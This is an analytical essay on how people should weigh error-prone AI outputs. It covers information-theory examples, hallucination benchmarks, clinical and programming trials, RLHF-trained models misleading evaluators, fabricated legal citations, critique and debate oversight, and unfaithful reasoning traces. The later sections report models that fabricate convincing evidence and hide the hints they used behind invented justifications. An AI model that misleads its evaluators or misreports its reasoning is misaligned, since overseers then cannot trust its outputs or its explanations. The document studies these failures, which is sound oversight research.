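Suppose 20% of the files in a project are defective. A tool flags 80% of the defective files and 10% of the sound ones, and the engineer knows all three figures. Out of every 100 files, the tool flags 16 defective files and 8 sound ones, so a flag raises the chance of a defect from 20% to 16/24, or 67%. The tool passes 4 defective files and 72 sound ones, so a pass lowers the chance of a defect to about 5%.

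| Verdict and actual state | Files per 100 | Probability of the actual state, before and after | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, defective | 16 | 20% → 67% | +1.74 |
| Flagged, sound | 8 | 80% → 33% | −1.26 |
| Passed, defective | 4 | 20% → 5% | −1.93 |
| Passed, sound | 72 | 80% → 95% | +0.24 |

The average information gain over all 100 files is 0.28 bits. Before using the tool, the engineer has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each file, so the tool removes a little over a third of it on average. The average gain is 0.74 bits for flagged files and 0.13 bits for passed files.

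An engineer who sees a false flag and becomes 67% confident that the file is faulty is being reasonable. A third of flagged files are sound, and the engineer can't tell which ones without looking at the code.

Finn and Lizier explain the losses in a companion paper, *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information* (2018). A flag tells the engineer that the file isn't one of the 76 that the tool passes, of which 72 are sound and 4 are defective. If the file is defective, ruling out the 72 sound files helps the engineer and ruling out the 4 defective ones does slight harm. If the file is sound, ruling out the 72 does the harm. Finn and Lizier write the gain as a difference between two positive quantities:

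gain = −log₂ P(message) − (−log₂ P(message, given the actual state)).

The tool flags 24% of all files, so the first quantity is 2.06 bits for any flag. The amount to subtract is 0.32 bits for a defective file, because the tool flags 80% of defective files, and 3.32 bits for a sound file, because it flags 10% of sound files.

A false flag from a better tool is therefore more misleading. If the tool flagged only 1% of sound files, a flag would raise the chance of a defect to 95%, and each false flag would mean a loss of 4.07 bits instead of 1.26. But false flags would be so rare that the average gain would rise from 0.28 to 0.44 bits.

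The example also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of how informative a tool is. This tool gives the right verdict on 88 files in 100. A tool that passed every file would be right on 80 of them, but the engineer would learn nothing from it.

Both sides of the dispute over whether information must be true can accept these numbers. Under alethic neutrality, a false flag is information with a negative gain. Under the veridicality thesis, the information is that the tool flagged the file and that two-thirds of flagged files are defective. By Dretske's standard, even a correct flag doesn't carry the information that the file is defective, because a flagged file still has a 33% chance of being sound.

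### Treating every verdict as nearly certain

A calibrated reader's confidence after a message matches how often messages of that kind are right. Suppose a second engineer uses the same tool but treats every verdict as 99% certain. They gain more than the first engineer from each correct verdict, 2.31 bits for a flag and 0.31 for a pass. But they lose 6.32 bits on a false flag and 4.32 on a missed defect. Their average is −0.09 bits per file, so by this measure they would do better without the tool.

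*Semantic Information Measure with Two Types of Probability for Falsification and Confirmation* (Lu, 2016) allows for negative information when people believe lies or wrong predictions. In Lu's theory, a reader's average information gain is what a calibrated reader would gain, minus a penalty for the difference between the reader's probabilities and the correct ones. In this example, a calibrated reader would gain 0.276 bits and the penalty is 0.364 bits, so the engineer's average gain is −0.088 bits. The penalty comes entirely from how the engineer interprets the verdicts, because a calibrated reader would be using the same tool.

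An engineer who treats every verdict as 98% certain gains an average of only 0.02 bits. If the engineer treats every verdict as certain, a single error makes the loss infinite.

These severe penalties come from the logarithm. Fallis and Lewis note that specialists disagree about how to measure the inaccuracy of a set of probabilities, and that many prefer the Brier rule, which squares the difference between a probability and the truth. The average squared error about defects is 0.16 without the tool, 0.118 for the engineer who is always 99% certain, and 0.091 for the calibrated one. By this measure, the overconfident engineer still benefits from the tool, but about two-fifths less than the calibrated engineer does. The calibrated engineer does better on both measures, but only on the logarithmic one does the overconfident engineer do worse with the tool than without it.

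### A source that always lies

The gain formula can be applied to the puzzle of the two guards. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, an honest source that always knows the answer provides 1 bit, and so does a known liar. A source that is right 10% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time each provide 0.53 bits. A source that is right half the time is the least informative, because neither believing its answers nor reversing them improves on guessing. Lu accounts for such cases by giving lies a negative degree of confirmation.

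With four equally likely answers, an honest source provides 2 bits, but a known liar who picks one of the three wrong answers at random provides only 0.42 bits. A reader who doesn't know about the lies can lose even more. On the yes-or-no question, a reader who is 90% sure of whatever the liar says loses 2.32 bits each time.

### Whether a measured rate applies

The calculation for the flagged files depends on error rates that the engineer knows, that stay the same, and that apply to the file at hand.

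A flag can mean something different in a new project even when the tool behaves exactly as before. If only 2% of the files in that project have a defect, the tool will flag about 16 defective files and 98 sound ones in every thousand, so a flagged file has a 14% chance of being defective instead of 67%. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (Lu, 2025) gives a comparable example from satellite navigation, in which a train passenger's phone shows a position slightly off the railway line. The passenger can infer that the train is on the part of the line nearest that position. For someone driving on a nearby road, the same position would indicate a point on the road.

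An average can also hide errors that gather in one kind of file. Suppose a project has 500 files that are easy to check and 500 that are hard to check, with 100 defective files in each group:

| Files | Defective files flagged | Sound files flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 95 of 100 | 5 of 400 | 95% |
| Hard to check | 65 of 100 | 75 of 400 | 46% |
| All | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 67% |

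The totals match the original example. But an engineer whose record of the tool comes mostly from the easy files will conclude that its flags are right 95% of the time. If they apply that figure to the hard files, they will lose an average of 1.1 bits per flag there, whereas an engineer who knew the true figure of 46% would gain 0.25 bits per flag. The mistake is easy to make because the engineer is least likely to discover wrong flags in the hard files.

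Fluency makes the difference between the groups harder to see. A person who is unsure often hesitates or becomes vague, and a listener can trust them less as a result. If the tool describes defects equally clearly in both groups, a reader who judges by the prose will trust all the flags equally, even though the two groups warrant different levels of trust.

Error rates can also change without warning. Companies often update a model while keeping its name, so an engineer may apply error rates measured in March to what is effectively a different tool in June.

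### A benchmark that counts only the hits

Public tests of AI reviewers do not always measure what a reader needs for this calculation. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten open-access psychology papers by altering or deleting text. General-purpose models and two commercial review tools then reviewed the papers. Another language model compared their comments with the list of planted errors, and Litvak spot-checked the matches. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30.

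These figures correspond to the 80% in the example, the share of defective files that the tool flags. Nothing corresponds to the 10%, because Litvak did not measure false positives, and without that rate nobody can calculate how likely a flagged passage is to contain an error. For instance, suppose that a fifth of the passages in a paper contain an error and that a system flags 71% of them. If it also flags 1% of sound passages, a flagged passage has a 95% chance of containing an error. If it flags 10% of sound passages, the chance is 64%. If it flags 71% of them, the chance is still 20%, so the flag gives no information.

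The number of comments each system made only loosely limits the share that could be right. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments. If each planted error it caught accounts for one comment, the other 441 may describe real faults that were already in the papers, or no fault at all. The share of its comments that are right could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 100%. On the same assumption, the share for Reviewer3, which made 125 comments, is between 24% and 100%. The system that caught the fewest errors might therefore have the highest share of correct comments.

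Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, which suggests that they often miss different ones. But their combined output also includes every system's false flags. Running the same model again caught no additional errors, so an engineer shouldn't treat two identical verdicts from one model as independent evidence.

The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about whether the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged their absence. So when an AI reviewer flags no missing material, that is little evidence that nothing is missing, even if it is reassuring when the reviewer flags no faulty calculations.

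The test also doesn't show whether its rates apply to ordinary papers. Litvak spread the planted errors across many categories, and nobody knows how common each category is in real research. Some model names in the test refer to whatever version the company currently offers, and the two commercial tools give no version.

### Guessing and abstaining

A source that doesn't know the answer can guess or say so. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures which of these a model tends to do with a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no search tools, and their instructions were to answer only if confident. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

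wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions).

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The formula leaves out correct answers, so these figures are not the share of a model's answers that are wrong. If a model had a rate of 59% and knew half the answers, about 37% of the answers it gave would be wrong. If it knew 90% of them, about 6% of the answers it gave would be wrong.

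A reader who receives an answer from a model needs to know how often the model is right when it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) allows an estimate for some models, because the firm also reports an overall score equal to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The estimates below ignore partly correct answers.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Questions answered wrongly | Answers given that are right |
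|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | about 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answers about 20 more questions in every 100 than Gemini 4 Carbon, with about 7 more right answers and 13 more wrong ones. If readers could tell which answers were guesses, they would lose nothing by having them. Otherwise, they have to trust every answer from Claude Opus 5.5 a little less.

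These rates raise the same questions of stability and relevance as the tool's. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October by removing some questions, adding others and correcting ambiguous ones, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Jackson and colleagues also found that different models led in different fields. And a model's rate of guessing when it must recall facts without tools is weak evidence of how often it will report a memory leak that doesn't exist.

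*AA-Omniscience* gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so a guess pays only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. More generally, if a wrong answer costs *k* times as much as a right one gains, guessing pays when the chance of being right is greater than

k / (1 + k).

An engineer who can test a suggested fix in seconds might set the penalty for a wrong answer, *k*, at 0.1, and would want any guess with more than a 9% chance of being right. For a drug dose that nobody will check, *k* might be 99, which raises the threshold to 99%. Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so *k* is 0 and every guess is rewarded. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, criticizes this and argues that "I do not know" is often better than a fluent guess, especially for an AI agent that acts on what it believes. On the report's factual tests,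 two of the three leading comparison models guessed at almost every question they couldn't answer correctly.

A labelled guess, such as "probably 1987, but I'm only 40% sure", lets the reader decide whether it is reliable enough to use. Suppose there are four equally likely answers and the model's guesses are right 40% of the time. A reader who believes the label gains an average of 0.08 bits, compared with 0 bits from "I don't know". If the model leaves out the label and the reader is 95% sure of the guess, they lose an average of 1.57 bits. A labelled guess is at least as good as an abstention if the label is accurate and the reader pays attention to it, because a reader who finds 40% too low can ignore the guess. The advantage is small in this example, but it grows if the reader can check the guess easily.

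Accurate labels are hard to get. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to complete 38 kinds of task and then rate their own answers from 1 to 10 in several ways. The models' confidence ratings were persistently too optimistic. Their ratings of how much effort a task had taken, or of their ability to do it, usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence did, though confidence was among the best predictors on tasks that mainly required recall. A reader can correct for the optimism by recording how often answers with each label are right. If answers labelled "90% sure" are right 60% of the time, the reader can treat the label as meaning 60%, as long as that rate holds for new questions.

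If the labels are unreliable and the reader can't correct them, abstaining is safer, but a model can abstain too often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests how much models know about various people, places and things. Two older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave acceptable descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama abstained far more often and gave false descriptions 30% of the time, compared with 59% for Gemma. GPT-oss-20B, however, declined to answer 56% of the questions, which severely limits its usefulness. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that abstains should also tell the user where to find reliable information.

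## Experiments with reviewers shown wrong AI outputs

Researchers have also measured how people respond to wrong outputs from an AI system whose error rates they don't know. Most of these experiments are in medicine or programming, where experts can establish the right answer in advance and count how often people miss it.

### Wrong advice in medicine

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations uncritically. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had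 put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Physicians given the original recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. For those given the altered recommendations, the figures were 73.3% and 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered first-choice accuracy there by about 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the averages probably include physicians who never read the errors.

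The trial compares wrong advice with correct advice and has no group without advice, so it doesn't show how these physicians would have done alone. Some of the gap may come from correct advice helping one group. However, correct advice doesn't always help. *AI Consilium* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI second opinions, describes an earlier randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own.

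*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how physicians responded to right and wrong advice. The 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites what it finds. The physicians judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer.

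The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time.

When CORA was wrong, physicians who had the right answer kept it much more often if no citation seemed to support CORA's answer. They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions without such a citation, but in only 8 of the 23 decisions with at least one. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so these figures don't prove that the citations caused the difference. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support for another one.

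The physicians also had good reason to take the citations seriously. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters thought a citation supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. In 144 decisions, a citation seemed supportive and either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first. CORA was right in 121 of these, so always switching to its answer would have produced 121 right answers. The physicians ended up with 101. Deferring to a citation could therefore be a reasonable policy and still lead a physician to abandon a right answer. The same policy would do more harm with a less accurate system.

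In studies of AI systems that read images, rather than language models, the size of the harm can vary widely. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

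In contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that adopting wrong AI advice harmed pathologists in only 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. The total includes all the observations in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the low figure could mean that the pathologists resisted wrong advice or that they rarely received any. Similarly, physicians in the dermatology study changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 3% of all their decisions, but they gave up a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong.

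### Programmers who judge wrong assertions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) studies a task closer to the engineer's. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a function's result has the required properties. In one example, a function should return "true" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A language model wrote an assertion for it that compares only numbers with different values. For the list 3, 3, the function correctly returns "true" because the numbers are zero apart, but the assertion reports an error.

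Eighty-six Python programmers each saw ten functions with assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both now old models. Half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the right assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Because they accepted 51% of the wrong assertions, a programmer's approval raised the chance that an assertion was right only from 50% to 59%.

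Most of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain language. Overall, the comments didn't improve the programmers' judgement. With inaccurate or incomplete comments, programmers were less accurate than with accurate ones, and more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy even when the system displayed visual explanations.

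Kaufman and Murali also asked ten developers to think aloud while they judged assertions. The developers often compared the parts of an assertion with the function's written description. This method can miss an error like the one in the example, because an assertion that checks for two numbers closer together than a threshold seems to match the description. A programmer has to think of a list with a repeated number to find the error.

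### Models trained on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people rate highly. If people can't tell whether an output is right, the training may reward outputs that only look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on two small models.

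One model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the passage, had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was correct. The other model wrote programs, and 10 students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own tests. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, programs that predict how people would rate an output. The table shows how well evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training.

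| Task | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | Evaluators' judgements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved more of their outputs. The students reviewing programs put in no less effort after the models were trained, since they spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, compared with 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests.

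The programming results suggest how reviewers can check a program and still miss its errors. The students usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program, and the training had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Some of its wrong programs passed every test a student wrote. In one example, a program passed all the student's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's. It was also hard to read, so the student had little to rely on except the tests. In the reading task, the trained model made up quotations and statistics that evaluators found more convincing than those the earlier model made up.

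Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this training was realistic. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, and the model in training saw only the beginning, which in almost nine cases out of ten was not enough to determine the answer. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. They repeated the version that used the general reward model, this time with full passages, a newer language model and different prompts. Accuracy rose to about 70%, and they no longer saw the reward go up while accuracy went down. They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators.

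Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose, because real evaluators don't have time to check long texts either. The criticism still seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It weakens the results about people less, because evaluators who had the passage or could run the program approved many more wrong outputs after the training, whatever caused the models to write as they did.

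*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern with other measures. RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test set in a marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). A reviewer could reject every false statement and still be misled by paltering.

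### Court cases that did not exist

In April 2025, retired magistrate judge Michael Wilner was deciding a dispute over documents in the insurance lawsuit *Lacey v. State Farm*. He was the special master, an official a court appoints to handle part of a case. A lawyer for the plaintiff had used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at another firm without mentioning the AI. They put the outline's legal research into the brief, and nobody checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities didn't exist.

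Wilner wrote in an order filed in May in the federal court for the Central District of California (C.D. Cal., 2025) that he had read the brief, found its authorities persuasive or at least intriguing, and looked them up to learn more, "only to find that they didn't exist". He said the plaintiff's use of AI "affirmatively misled me" and had almost led him to include the invented material in a judicial order.

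Wilner's check kept the fabrications out of his decision but didn't reveal how many there were. When he asked the lawyers about two citations he couldn't verify, they removed both and resubmitted the brief with about six other AI errors still in it. He learned of those only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves. The two missing authorities were evidence about the source of all the research, but the lawyers corrected them as isolated mistakes.

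In a footnote, Wilner acknowledged that the inventions were not far from the actual law, but he called this a weak defence. A citation contains two claims, one about what the law is and one about which court said so. The first can be nearly true while the second is false, and a judge who cites a case in an order needs both to be true. A measure of closeness to the truth would capture the fault in the brief only if it gave weight to the second claim. Wilner refused to consider the brief, denied the plaintiff the documents, and ordered the two law firms to pay $31,100.

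### Critiques written by models

AI outputs can also help people find errors in other AI outputs. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticize summaries of texts. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them.

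*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) extended the method to computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The researchers then trained a model, CriticGPT, using contractors' ratings of its critiques. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, although these contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

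CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, as in Output B, much more often than the contractors did. The researchers found that models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the actual fault. They could adjust how many comments CriticGPT made, but they didn't know what balance would be best for a reviewer. In the example of the flagged files, making more comments is like flagging more of the defective files but also more of the sound ones.

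Some contractors started from a critique that CriticGPT had written, and could delete, edit or add comments. These human-model teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people working without help, but also included more invented bugs. A contractor can often test a comment by looking at the code it quotes, which may be why they deleted so many. Used this way, a comment directs the contractor to code worth checking, and a false one mainly wastes the time spent checking it.

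The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers that a first contractor had rated as flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference comes partly from CriticGPT having chosen which answers the contractors would review again, though that selection is also useful to a reviewer with limited time.

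McAleese and colleagues warn that an invented bug could lead a person to make a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. They measured how often the critiques contained invented bugs, but not how often those bugs made someone reject good code. They also used short programs, so the results provide little evidence about faults that spread across many files.

### Judges who hear both sides

A critique gives the reviewer one opinion about an answer, while a debate has two people or models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to oversee AI. In many of the experiments, the debaters have read a short story that the judge hasn't, and one argues for the correct answer to a question about it while the other argues for a wrong one.

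The early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that judges who read one argument for each answer were no more accurate than judges who read none. Short excerpts from the story did improve accuracy. In a second experiment, each side could also reply to the other, but the judges still didn't improve.

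Longer debates worked better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) compared debates between people with advice from a single person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing the single adviser. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, with questions about a story the judges couldn't read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool showed the judge which quotations were genuine, so a debater couldn't gain much by inventing one.

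McAleese and colleagues note that judges in that work were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. The evaluators in the RLHF experiment, by contrast, did worse when the model became more convincing. One likely reason is that a persuasive debater can also expose the faults in a false argument, whereas those evaluators heard only one side. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the experiments were different and used different models.

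Whether debate helps depends on the kind of question. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested it in 2024 with weaker language models, rather than people, as judges. On all their tasks, judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who had been assigned an answer to argue for. Compared with judges answering alone, debate helped on reading questions where only the debaters had the text, but results were mixed on tasks where everyone had the same facts.

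Most of these experiments also guarantee that one of the two sides is right, which ordinary reviewers can't count on. If one tool blames line 40 for a crash and another blames line 41, but the bug is somewhere else, an engineer who picks the better argument will still be wrong. The disagreement may be more useful as a reason to open the file and check the code.

### Checks, opposition and warnings

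Wrong outputs seem to do less harm when the reader can check them easily, when someone argues against them, and when the reader has been warned. The experiments support some of these conditions more strongly than others.

The importance of easy checks is mostly an inference from comparing studies. Wen and colleagues gave every evaluator of the same task the same time limit, and Kaufman and Murali gave every programmer the code, so neither study shows what would have happened if checking had been easier or harder. Parrish and colleagues came closest to varying the difficulty of checking, since their judges did better with excerpts from the story, which gave them direct evidence.

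A quick check must also tend to reject wrong outputs. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct, every correct program passes a reviewer's tests, and 90% of the wrong ones pass too. A program that passes then has a 53% chance of being correct, so passing is almost no evidence of correctness. The dermatologists' citations worked better than this on average, but a citation can support an answer in general without applying to the particular patient.

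The time needed to check outputs matters more as models produce more of them. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, set groups of AI agents to work on research problems for a few weeks and estimated that fully reviewing the results would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, in which 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. People in this position have to leave some outputs unchecked, and may miss errors in them unless something else alerts them.

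The evidence about opposition is more direct. When Michael and colleagues replaced a single adviser with two opposing ones, accuracy rose by ten points. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) had novices fix a machine-learning program with help from one of two versions of a chatbot, one more agreeable than the other. Both groups asked about equally many questions based on misconceptions and relied on the chatbot about equally often. But the more agreeable version confirmed far more of the misconceptions, and its users spent significantly more time relying on it when they shouldn't have. In these cases, the false idea came from the user, and the chatbot failed to object.

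In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in a randomized trial. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average from three language models of different families. The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

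The trial shows that the package as a whole helped, but not which part did. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, whereas physicians could use the traffic light to decide which recommendations to doubt. The light also drew on the opinions of three other models, so it gave physicians some opposition as well as a warning. The light probably accounted for most of the improvement, because a general reminder that AI makes mistakes gives a reader no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. The physicians in the 2025 trial had received 20 hours of general training and still did worse with wrong advice, but that trial can't show whether the training helped because everyone in it had been trained.

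A warning about a particular case can be wrong too. If the three models share ChatGPT's mistake, a green light may make a physician less likely to question it, much as a supportive citation seems to have done for the dermatologists. An engineer who uses a second AI tool to rate the first one's comments therefore needs to know how often both make the same mistake.

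## Reasoning traces that misreport how an answer was reached

Many models work through a problem in a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reviewer can read the trace to look for the step that led to a wrong answer. Suppose the engineer's file contains an old note from a colleague who blamed line 40 for crashes, and the AI tool based Output A on that note. If the trace includes the note, the engineer knows that the tool has only repeated the colleague's opinion. If the trace omits the note and contains an analysis of the code instead, the engineer may treat Output A as independent support for that opinion.

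Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

### Testing traces with hints

Researchers usually can't observe how a model reached an answer, so they introduce an influence that they know about. A typical test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
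3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, which suggests that it used the hint.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint.

In April 2025, Anthropic published results for its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. Some hints suggested wrongdoing, for example by telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Claude mentioned these hints 41% of the time and R1 19%. Traces that omitted the hints were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space.

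In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the test they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often made up arguments for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's example, the model gets a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer and a hint that wrongly points to fish. It writes a long explanation of why fish increases the risk and never mentions the hint. A reader of that trace would get a false claim about fish and a false impression of why the model chose that answer.

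Anthropic acknowledges that quizzes with planted hints are contrived and that its questions were not hard enough to make the models rely on written reasoning. The second limitation is more serious, because a model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything about it.

Step 3 can also go wrong. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 198 multiple-choice questions twice without hints. It got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second round had included correct hints, those 16 changes would have looked like hint use, and the traces would have counted as unfaithful for not mentioning hints that had made no difference.

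### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

METR studied what happens when a hint is too complicated to use without written reasoning. It collected 199 difficult maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes guessing impractical, and gave each model only the problems it had failed in all ten attempts. If a model then solved a problem when given a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint.

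The 131 hints ranged from stating the answer outright to posing a small puzzle. In one puzzle, two colleagues email about a brainteaser in which a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, so the piece was 11 inches long. One colleague mentions that the target answer is the brainteaser's answer plus 4, which makes 15. METR tested how often each model could work out a hint when it had to reply immediately with only a number. If a model succeeded no more than 1% of the time, METR classified the hint as requiring written reasoning.

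METR suggests thinking of a trace as a scratchpad that the model uses, not as a story about its reasoning. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper writes down the intermediate results because they need them, whatever they later tell people about how they got the answer.

METR made up a short trace in which the hint is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model fails to solve the original problem, then writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 and 2, which is 16. Later it adds 7 and answers 23. The dream never happened, and the trace doesn't mention the hint, so it fails the usual faithfulness test. But it shows all the arithmetic that leads from the hint to the answer. METR therefore calls it faithful in a relaxed sense, which requires a trace either to mention the hint or to show every major step in using it. In a second invented trace, the model credits 23 to divine inspiration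 and shows no arithmetic, so the trace fails both standards.

The models often failed the strict standard even with complicated hints, but they almost never failed the relaxed one. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the hint required written reasoning, and found three in which the trace plausibly neither mentioned the hint nor showed the steps. Even in those three, the model may have solved the problem without the hint. METR's researchers checked only the traces that OpenAI's model o3 had marked as unfaithful, so the count would not include any that o3 missed.

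METR also tested whether a reader who isn't told if there was a hint can work it out from the trace. The reader was again o3, which saw the maths problem, the trace and the answer. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a hint and 96.2% of the runs without a hint. It identified about 99% even when the hint was so simple that the model didn't need to write anything down. Models often didn't mention such hints in their traces, but o3 could probably detect them because the working didn't lead to the correct answer to a very hard problem.

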